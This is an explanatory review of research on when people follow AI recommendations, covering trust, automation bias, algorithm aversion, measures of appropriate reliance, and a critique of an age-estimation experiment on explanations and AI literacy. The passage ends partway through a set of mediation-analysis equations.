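# How explanations, AI literacy and mental models affect whether people follow AI recommendations

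## What it means to follow an AI recommendation

A decision-support system is software that recommends a decision which a person then makes. For example, a recruiter might see an applicant's CV beside an AI system's suitability score of 38 out of 100 and its advice to reject him. She can reject him or invite him to an interview anyway. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, gives the usual reason for dividing the work this way. In justice, business and healthcare, there are often safety, ethical and legal reasons not to leave the whole decision to a machine, while people who work without help make mistakes and lose time. The hope is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which depends on how the recruiter uses the score.

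If she rejects the applicant, she has followed the recommendation (some studies call this compliance). Following describes only the final decision. She may have read the CV first, noticed that the applicant lacks a licence the job requires, and decided to reject the application before she looked at the score. In that case she agreed with the system without relying on it, since reliance means letting the recommendation affect the decision. Someone who sees only her final choice cannot tell agreement from reliance, and much of the work in measuring reliance is separating the two.

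If the applicant would have done the job well, the recommendation to reject him is wrong, and a recruiter who follows it over-relies on the system. If he would have failed at the job, the recommendation is right, and a recruiter who gives it too little weight and invites him under-relies. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A recruiter who accepts every score never under-relies but over-relies whenever the system is wrong, and the reverse is true of one who ignores every score. A change that makes people follow AI more may therefore improve or worsen their decisions, depending on which recommendations they begin to accept.

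The screen may also show an explanation, which is information intended to show the recruiter why the system gave that score. A common form, feature attribution, shows how much each part of the input counted for or against the output. For example, it might show that two years out of work took 20 points off the score and a forklift certificate added 5.

People's general knowledge of AI may also affect whether they follow its recommendations. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define AI literacy as the competencies that allow people to judge AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They drew these competencies from 150 documents, including university syllabuses, textbooks and opinion polls, and grouped them under five questions, from what AI is to how people perceive it. The competencies include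 recognising that a product uses AI and knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well or badly. Programming is not required, because most people who encounter AI in daily life will never need to program it.

A mental model is a user's picture of what a particular AI system does, how it works and where it fails, whereas AI literacy applies to AI in general. For example, a recruiter may imagine that hiring software weighs a career the way an experienced colleague would, when it actually compares the CV with those of people the firm hired before. Long and Magerko point out that people who know little about AI still form "folk theories" of it, which influence how they use it whether or not the theories are accurate. Users can also believe they understand a system when they don't.

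### Why researchers separate trust from following

The recruiter might tell a researcher that she trusts the system and still overrule it on this applicant. Lee and See (2004) built their account around that possibility in *Trust in automation*, a review whose vocabulary much later work has adopted. They define trust, whether in a person or a machine, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable, and they treat reliance as a behaviour.

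Lee and See link trust to behaviour through a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A recruiter who believes that the scores were right about last year's hires feels that she can depend on them, and so intends to follow them today. Lee and See list workload, the operator's confidence in her own ability, lack of time and the effort of using the automation as factors that can stop behaviour from matching trust. The recruiter may follow a score she doubts because she has two hundred CVs to clear by the evening, or overrule a score she respects because she has hired warehouse staff for twenty years.

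Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust differently, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. Their definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote. Lee and See object that if trust already includes the intention or the act, researchers can no longer separate its effect from that of workload or self-confidence. The distinction matters for the evidence on explanations, because a questionnaire in which users report more trust after seeing an explanation measures an attitude. It does not show whether they followed the system more, or whether they followed it at the right moments.

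Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also define "resolution" as how much trust changes when capability changes. A recruiter who trusts the software equally for warehouse jobs, where it does well, and for design jobs, where it does badly, has poor resolution even if her trust is about right on average.

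Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to a failure to monitor the machine or to a biased decision. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it. Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance in experiments on AI advice, but they often describe a habitual way of working with a machine, while those experiments usually count single recommendations.

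Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Disuse is not always irrational. Parasuraman and Riley trace it largely to false alarms, which become common when designers don't account for how rare the danger is. Suppose one flight in a thousand has a certain fault, and an alarm detects every such fault but also goes off on one in a hundred flights without it. About ten in eleven alarms would then be false, so a crew that learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false.

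What people say about following a computer's advice can differ widely from what they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulation in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

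### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported an early test of it, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.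 Skitka calls the misses omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors. Only commission errors are over-reliance in the sense of following a wrong recommendation.

The students who had the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted it slightly, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

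Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The 1999 abstract stresses that unaided students outperformed aided ones, but this is true only for the events on which the aid failed. By subtraction from Skitka's figures, aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on a fifth of events would bring no gain. Over-reliance and a net benefit can therefore occur in the same data, and a study that reports only one of them is incomplete.

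Professionals can show automation bias too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave airline-type scenarios to pilots of highly automated aircraft. Telling the pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, this finding came from a later look at the data, and those pilots may simply be more careful people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines the problem through incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences.

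Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people choose a human over an algorithm that would serve them better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to tie their incentives to either a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Algorithm aversion may also lead to worse forecasts outside the laboratory. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many used no algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors, although better-run firms might be both more likely to use algorithms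 and better at forecasting.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture and predicting which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom. The effect was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

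Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues varied whether people believed the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Both mainly compared an algorithm with another person. The recruiter, however, is choosing between the score and her own reading of the CV, and appreciation weakened when people compared an algorithm with their own judgment. We can't predict what she will do from either label, and neither aversion nor appreciation is a fixed trait of people in general.

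### What explanations and AI literacy should achieve

Researchers and designers expect explanations to help users catch errors. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA, the US defence research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) accept that explanations aim partly to persuade, but hold that they should persuade only by helping users understand how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. The recruiter, for example, might see that two years out of work lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, find in the CV that he spent them caring for a parent, judge that this has no bearing on the job, and overrule the score.

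If an explanation helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, they should follow wrong recommendations less often and right ones at least as often as before. If they follow both kinds more often, the explanation has made the system more convincing without making its errors easier to see. Romeo and Conti concluded from their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate.

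The other expectation is that people who know more about AI judge it better. Long and Magerko argue that knowing what AI can do helps people decide when to trust it, and that understanding how it works helps them form more accurate mental models. If they are right, people who know more about AI should accept fewer wrong recommendations and reject fewer right ones, the same pattern as before. They based this proposal on a survey of the literature and offered it as a starting point for discussion. They did not test whether more AI-literate people make better decisions with AI.

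Knowing that an aid is fallible may be too little knowledge, or the wrong kind, to keep people from following its mistakes. In an early study, Skitka told students who used an aid that it could give faulty instructions, and 37 of the 40 remembered this correctly at the end. The students still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

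## How following is measured, and when it is appropriate

The simplest measure of following is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. If a recruiter reviews 100 CVs and her final decision matches the software's recommendation on 85 of them, her agreement rate is 85 per cent. A researcher can calculate this from the records of almost any decision-support system, without asking what the recruiter thought beforehand. But she might have reached 80 of those 85 decisions alone. If the firm then buys software that happens to agree more often with her own judgment, her agreement rate will rise even though she gives the advice no more weight.

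When the answer is a number, people rarely match the AI exactly, so some researchers measure how far the final answer is from the AI's. *Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance* (Kühl, Meske and colleagues, 2024) used this measure in a task where people guessed ages. Suppose the AI estimates that the person in a photograph is 40. A user who would have said 39 without the AI, and still says 39, scores as nearly compliant although the advice had no effect. Another user thinks the person is 25, sees the advice and says 35. She scores as less compliant because her answer is five years from the AI's, even though the advice moved her by ten. Random assignment helps when researchers compare groups, since two large groups would probably have given similar answers without the AI, but it can't show which individuals the advice influenced.

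Many experiments ask people for a first answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer, so that influence can be separated from agreement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. Researchers can use it to calculate a switch rate, which is how often users give up their first answer for the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this measure with 249 people who answered logical reasoning questions. The rate depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those where the user first disagreed with the AI. A user who at first disagrees on 40 of 100 questions, and switches on 20, has switched on half of the disagreements but only a fifth of the questions.

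For numerical answers, the corresponding measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A user who first guesses 30, sees advice of 40 and settles on 35 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in their work on algorithm appreciation.

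The ratio can be extreme or undefined when the first answer is close or equal to the advice. Someone who moves from 39 to 42 after advice of 40 has a weight of 3, and someone who starts at 40 has no weight because the denominator is zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, therefore leaves out rounds with a gap of less than five units and sets any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. As a result, people who moved away from the advice get the same weight as people who ignored it. The average weights were 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. When participants saw two AI recommendations at once, the researchers instead fitted a formula for how the final forecast combined all the inputs. The weights were 0.37 for a company's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast.

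An average weight of 0.4 may mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way to the advice, or that two in five people adopted it outright and the others ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separates these possibilities by counting how many people changed their answers and then looking at the weights of those who did. More people changed their answers after AI advice than after human advice in tasks on art, cities and census data, but fewer did in a task on sarcasm. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, counts any positive weight as reliance, so a user who moves an estimate one year towards advice that differs from it by ten years is counted the same as one who adopts the advice.

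### Four outcomes when the user and the AI disagree

Agreement, distance, switching and weight of advice all measure how much people follow AI advice. To judge whether people follow it at the right times, a researcher also needs to know the correct answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose a method for tasks with two possible answers. They consider only cases in which the user's first answer differs from the advice, so one of the two must be right. There are then four possible outcomes, depending on whether the user's first answer was right and whether the user switched to the advice.

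| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Some researchers call the first of these a "positive consultation" and the last a "negative consultation".

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the user's first answer agrees with the advice. If the final decision matches both, researchers can't tell whether the user relied on the advice or already agreed with it. If it matches neither, the user followed neither the advice nor her own first answer.

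They build two rates on the four outcomes:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / disagreements in which the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = first answers kept against wrong advice / disagreements in which the advice was wrong

The first rate is the share of correct advice that users adopt, and the second is the share of wrong advice that they resist. A user who always adopted correct advice and resisted wrong advice would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this in practice, partly because some AI errors are random, with no pattern that a person could notice.

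The scheme needs extending when there are more than two options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. If a patient has a cold and a participant switches from influenza to the AI's answer of dengue, both answers are wrong, and the case fits none of the four outcomes.

Schemmer and colleagues used their rates to study 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw an explanation, a feature attribution that highlighted the words behind the verdict. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants adopted 30 per cent of the correct advice without explanations and 39 per cent with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant.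 They resisted wrong advice about equally often, 72 per cent of the time without explanations and 69 per cent with them.

Without explanations, participants accepted 30 per cent of correct advice and 28 per cent of wrong advice. People who simply tend to keep their first answer would also switch about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 per cent of wrong advice that participants resisted as a sign that they could recognise it, but the two acceptance rates together suggest otherwise. With explanations, participants were a little more discriminating, accepting 39 per cent of correct advice and 31 per cent of wrong advice.

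### How more switching can lower accuracy

Suppose users disagree with an AI on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 and the user in 40. One group of users sees explanations and the other does not. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
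| Switches to the AI's answer | 40 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Correct final answers | 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

Without explanations, users switch to the AI's answer in 30 of the cases where it is right and 10 of those where it is wrong. They get 30 answers right by switching and 30 by keeping their own. With explanations, they switch in 42 and 24 cases respectively, and get 42 answers right by switching but only 16 by keeping their own. Researchers who measured only switching would find a large increase, from 40 to 66 per cent, and might call the explanations a success, even though accuracy fell from 60 to 58 per cent.

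*To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the share of correct advice that users adopt by the share of wrong advice they adopt. In the example, this ratio falls from 2 (50 per cent over 25) to about 1.2 (70 over 60), so the explanations made users less selective. The ratio can also be high for people who rarely follow the AI. A user who adopts 4 per cent of correct advice and 1 per cent of wrong advice scores 4 despite rejecting 96 per cent of the correct advice.

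Whether the explanations do harm also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements and users adopted and resisted advice at the same rates, they would get 55 right without explanations and 64 with them. The explanations begin to help once the AI is right in about 64 of the 100. Schemmer and colleagues included a lot of wrong advice in their test to get enough cases of each kind. Such a test may therefore show a different effect on accuracy from the one users would experience with the same system at work. The rates of adopting and resisting advice are less affected by how often the AI is wrong, although people may also become warier of an AI that often makes mistakes.

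Real experiments show a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples followed correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could lie anywhere between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent.

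A single score for appropriate reliance can hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no difference between correct and wrong advice in how much the explanations changed following. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise such a score. The researchers warn against reading the gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

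### What a first answer adds, and what asking for it changes

When a recruiter wrongly rejects a good applicant, her answer before seeing the software's recommendation shows whether the software misled her or only confirmed her own mistake. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important.

But asking for a first answer changes the task. A recruiter who must answer before seeing the score has already read the CV and has a view to defend. Schemmer and colleagues point out that answering first may reduce over-reliance. It may also anchor people to their own answer, which the researchers suggest could explain why their participants adopted so little correct advice. Recruiters who normally see the score beside the CV from the start may follow it more than such an experiment would suggest.

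*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others gave their own prediction first and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first lost less by following the AI too often or too rarely, but lost slightly more by choosing the wrong recommendations to follow. Answering first seems to have improved how often people followed the AI, but not their ability to tell which recommendations to follow.

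First answers may also stop being independent of the AI as people gain experience with it. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of their system could affect participants' answers before they saw its advice, so they added trial order to their analysis. A recruiter who has watched the software reject fifty applicants with career gaps may begin to reject such applicants herself. Her first answers will then match the software's, and measures based only on disagreements will miss its influence.

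Using a control group that never sees the AI avoids some of these problems. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for datasets that don't record people's answers before they see the advice. Suppose 40 per cent of recruiters without the software make a decision on a CV that differs from its recommendation, compared with 30 per cent of recruiters with the software. The advice appears to have changed the decisions of 10 in every 40 recruiters who would otherwise have decided differently, an acceptance rate of 25 per cent. The researchers calculate this rate for each case and average the results separately for correct and wrong recommendations.

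This method doesn't change the task, but it gives only a rate for the group and doesn't show which recruiters changed their minds. If everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI, nobody can switch, and the researchers chose to set the rate for that case to zero. This lowers the average, even though such cases contain no evidence that anyone rejected the advice.

### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

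Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so researchers can ask people about it directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire tended to agree with the AI's advice more, with a correlation of 0.425. Trust scores therefore accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement.

The same study found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the system less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Low trust may therefore accompany the kind of checking that catches errors, and a designer who tries to raise trust scores might discourage that checking.

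In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants adopted by nine percentage points, but average trust was almost the same with explanations (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without them (4.45). A researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour. Participants who trusted the AI more adopted more correct advice, but they also resisted wrong advice less often. A higher trust score was therefore associated with following advice in general and didn't show that a person followed it at the right times. Schemmer and colleagues measured trust after the task, so participants' experience of following the AI may have shaped their answers.

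### What studies choose to measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, which could make AI advice look more harmful than it is. Ten reported Schemmer and colleagues' rate for adopting correct advice, and nine reported their rate for resisting wrong advice. Eight studies reported agreement rates, and eight reported switch rates. Twenty studies asked participants for a first answer in at least part of the experiment.

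Raees and Papangelis found 729 results from 2018 onwards. Their figures describe the more careful part of the field because they excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Such measures must be more common in research on AI advice as a whole than among the 22 they included.

Even within this group, studies define over-reliance differently. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up following a wrong recommendation over-relies, whatever they thought first. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who count only people who give up a correct answer. A recruiter who had already decided to reject a good applicant, and does so after the software also recommends rejection, over-relies under the first definition but not the second. The remaining two studies classify reliance by whether the technology's influence on the person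 was beneficial or detrimental. They use "beneficial over-reliance" for a user who corrects a mistake by taking the AI's advice, which Schemmer and colleagues would call correct AI reliance. The same over-reliance rate in two papers may therefore reflect quite different behaviour.

Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Most work of this kind involves classification, where each case has a single correct answer, so the four outcomes are easy to count. They are harder to apply when an AI drafts a report, because a user may accept one paragraph and rewrite the next.

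### Comparing users with the best possible decision-maker

Counting outcomes after the fact can penalise people for bad luck. Suppose that when a recruiter and the software disagree about drivers, the software is right nine times in ten, and nothing on the CV shows when it is wrong. She should follow it every time. One time in ten, she will make a wrong decision that counts as over-reliance under the four outcomes, although she could not have chosen better with what she knew.

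Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. In the invented example, the users with explanations got 58 answers right, while the AI alone would have got 60, so it seems they should have followed it more. But 24 of their 42 errors came from accepting wrong advice, so it also seems they should have followed it less.

They separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the more likely one. The appropriate reliance level is how often this decision-maker would choose the AI's answer. People who follow the AI more often than that over-rely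 on it, and people who follow it less often under-rely.

To see what mistakes cost, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that a rational decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real users did.
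- The last is the score that the real users achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

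Suppose the 100 disagreements in the invented example fall into two kinds that an attentive user could tell apart. In 50 of them the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and in the other 50 it is right 30 per cent of the time. Always following the AI still gets 60 right, which is the baseline. A rational decision-maker follows the AI on the first kind and the person on the second, and gets 45 plus 35, or 80, right. This means following the AI in half of the disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50 per cent.

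| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 40% | 66% |
| Real score | 60 | 58 |
| Best score at that reliance level | 72 | 73.6 |
| Reliance loss | 8 points (40%) | 6.4 points (32%) |
| Discrimination loss | 12 points (60%) | 15.6 points (78%) |

Users rely on the AI too little without explanations and too much with them. Those with explanations are further from the ideal rate of reliance but lose fewer points as a result, because rejecting the AI where it is strong loses more points than accepting it where it is weak. This is why Guo and colleagues measure the loss in points scored instead of distance from the ideal rate. In both groups, most of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so telling users to follow it more often, or less often, would recover only the smaller part.

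Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than they should have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Accepting the advice on the wrong questions reduced it much more, and explanations did not significantly lessen that loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations might do more good if they helped people see where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting how much people trust it overall.

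The baseline can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI outperformed the participants so consistently that a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering their judgments. In every condition that Guo and colleagues examined, always following the AI would have produced better results than the participants achieved. Telling participants the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting words in the review, but a smaller discrimination loss.

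The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews. If each review appears only once in the data, a calculation using the raw data in effect assumes that the rational decision-maker knows every answer in advance. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this high estimate for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a lower one, and report that their conclusions held. Their method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates, such as when a user guesses 30, sees advice of 40 and settles on 35.

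## An experiment joining explanations, AI literacy and mental models

In their age-guessing experiment, Kühl and colleagues asked whether explanations bring people's answers closer to the AI's, whether people with higher AI literacy behave differently, and whether mental models connect explanations or AI literacy to following the AI. They measured following by how close people's answers came to the AI's. The full experiment appears in a preprint from June 2024. An earlier short conference paper, *Do you comply with AI?* (Kühl, Lobana and Meske, 2019), discussed explanations and employees' compliance.

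### The task and the two displays

Participants first guessed the ages of people in five photographs without help. They then guessed five more ages with the AI's estimate beside each photo. A control group stopped there. Everyone else went on to a third stage, where they saw five photos with the AI's estimates and one of two explanations. The researchers drew the photos at random from a pool of 200. Each stage also included a picture of someone obviously very young or very old, so the researchers could catch people who clicked through without looking.

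Kühl and colleagues recruited 562 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After excluding one person who failed the attention checks, they had 120 people in a control group, 220 who saw a probability chart and 221 who saw an image overlay. The average age was 26, and 44 per cent were students. The paper does not report whether the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, or whether they checked that the groups behaved alike before the explanations appeared.

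The AI was a neural network that estimated ages with an average error of about 2.9 years. It gave a probability to each of 101 possible ages. The chart showed the 40 most probable ages as bars, with the top five in red. The bars were low because the total of 100 per cent was spread over so many ages. In the paper's example, the vertical axis reaches only 10 per cent.

A chart of this kind shows how sure the AI is, but not whether wrinkles, grey hair or something else led to the estimate. Suppose the AI estimates 36 and the red bars run from 34 to 38. A participant who was thinking of 30 sees almost no bar there, and may well move towards 36 without knowing what the estimate was based on.

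The overlay came from LIME, a feature-attribution method. It coloured parts of the photo green if they counted towards the estimate and red if against, with darker colours for stronger influence. Participants read a short guide to the colours, which also warned them that the AI might be wrong. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, points out that highlighted regions of an image may not match any concept people can describe. For example, a green patch on the forehead does not show whether the network responded to wrinkles, the lighting or the hairline, or why the patch supports an estimate of 36 rather than 46.

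### Two self-ratings and a questionnaire

Kühl and colleagues measured AI literacy by adding two self-ratings on five-point scales, one for skill with AI and one for how much the person used it. Participants averaged 2.5 on both. This measure is much narrower than Long and Magerko's definition. A person who uses AI every day could score high without knowing anything about how a network misjudges faces.

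Participants answered a questionnaire about their mental models of the AI's goal, its task and its process, meaning how it arrives at an estimate. Answers within each topic agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency usually read on a scale from 0 to 1) between 0.81 and 0.95. People can answer consistently and still be wrong about the system. Someone who is sure that the network counts wrinkles will rate her understanding of the process highly each time, even if the network doesn't count them.

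The questionnaire therefore measures felt understanding, whereas Mueller and colleagues say a good mental model should help a user interpret and predict what a system does, mentally simulate its operation and know its limits. Researchers usually study mental models through structured interviews or by questioning people while they work. In the age task, participants could have been shown a badly lit photo and asked whether the AI's estimate would be too high or too low. In an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) separately measured how the managers perceived explanations of recruiting recommendations and how well they actually understood them.

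### What changed when explanations appeared

Both groups that saw explanations gave answers closer to the AI's than the controls did. Each group's answers were also closer to the AI's in the third stage than in the second, when the group saw only the estimate. The chart and overlay groups did not differ significantly from each other. Kühl and colleagues conclude that explanations increase compliance.

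The design does not support that conclusion, because no group did the AI stage twice without explanations. By the third stage, people had already guessed ten ages, five of them with the AI. They may have become used to the AI or tired, and either could bring their answers closer to its estimates. As an invented example, suppose the chart group's answers moved from 4.0 to 3.2 years away from the AI's estimates, while those of a group that saw only estimates in both stages moved from 4.0 to 3.5. Then 0.5 of the 0.8 years would be due to repeating the task and 0.3 to the chart. The experiment did not collect the data needed to calculate the real figures.

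Judging by the reported p-values, the comparison with the controls also seems to have a problem. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.) The p-value for the comparison of all three groups was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. If each of the 561 people contributed one average score, group membership accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in distance from the AI. The p-value for the overlay group's own change between stages was 0.013, which in a group of 221 corresponds to at most 3 per cent of the variation.

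The gap between the control group and the overlay group was far larger than the overlay group's own small change. If the two groups had behaved alike when they saw only the AI's estimate, the gap and the change should have been about the same size. Perhaps the controls differed from the others from the start, or perhaps the comparison included their unaided guesses. Either way, the overlay probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

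In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) compared how people guessed ages from photos with and without an explanation of an AI's estimate. They randomly assigned 1,058 people to conditions of about 83 people each. One group saw only the AI's estimate, and another also saw an overlay marking the parts of the photo that influenced the estimate. Guesses from people who saw the overlay were 0.4 years closer to the AI's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 years closer to 0.4 years further away.

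That result is compatible with no effect or a modest one, like the small change in Kühl and colleagues' overlay group. Their chart group changed much more clearly (p = 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁶), but Chu and colleagues did not test a probability chart. It is unclear how much of the chart group's change came from practice.

Ratings of the AI's process also rose, by 0.24 standard deviations in the chart group and 0.30 in the overlay group. Ratings of its task rose by 0.17 in the chart group and did not change significantly in the overlay group. Ratings of its goal stayed about the same in both groups, which Kühl and colleagues expected because the goal of the task had not changed. The lack of a repeated stage affects these results too, since people may feel they understand a system better after using it longer and answering the same questions again.

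People can also find an explanation reasonable when it contains no information about the AI. Chu and colleagues showed some participants random overlays, which the researchers generated without looking at the photo and mostly highlighted the background. These participants rated the explanations 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, compared with 5.37 among people who saw genuine ones. If people feel they understand the AI better after seeing an overlay, that is therefore weak evidence that they learned how it works.

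### How literacy can push in two directions

Kühl and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of equations that estimates several relationships at once. They used it to ask whether mental models mediate the effect of AI literacy on compliance, which means that literacy changes the mental model and the mental model changes compliance. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, set out the basic method in three equations. With literacy as the cause, they are:

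compliance = i₁ + c × literacy + e₁

mental model = i₂ + a × literacy + e₂

compliance = i₃ + c′ × literacy + b × mental model + e₃

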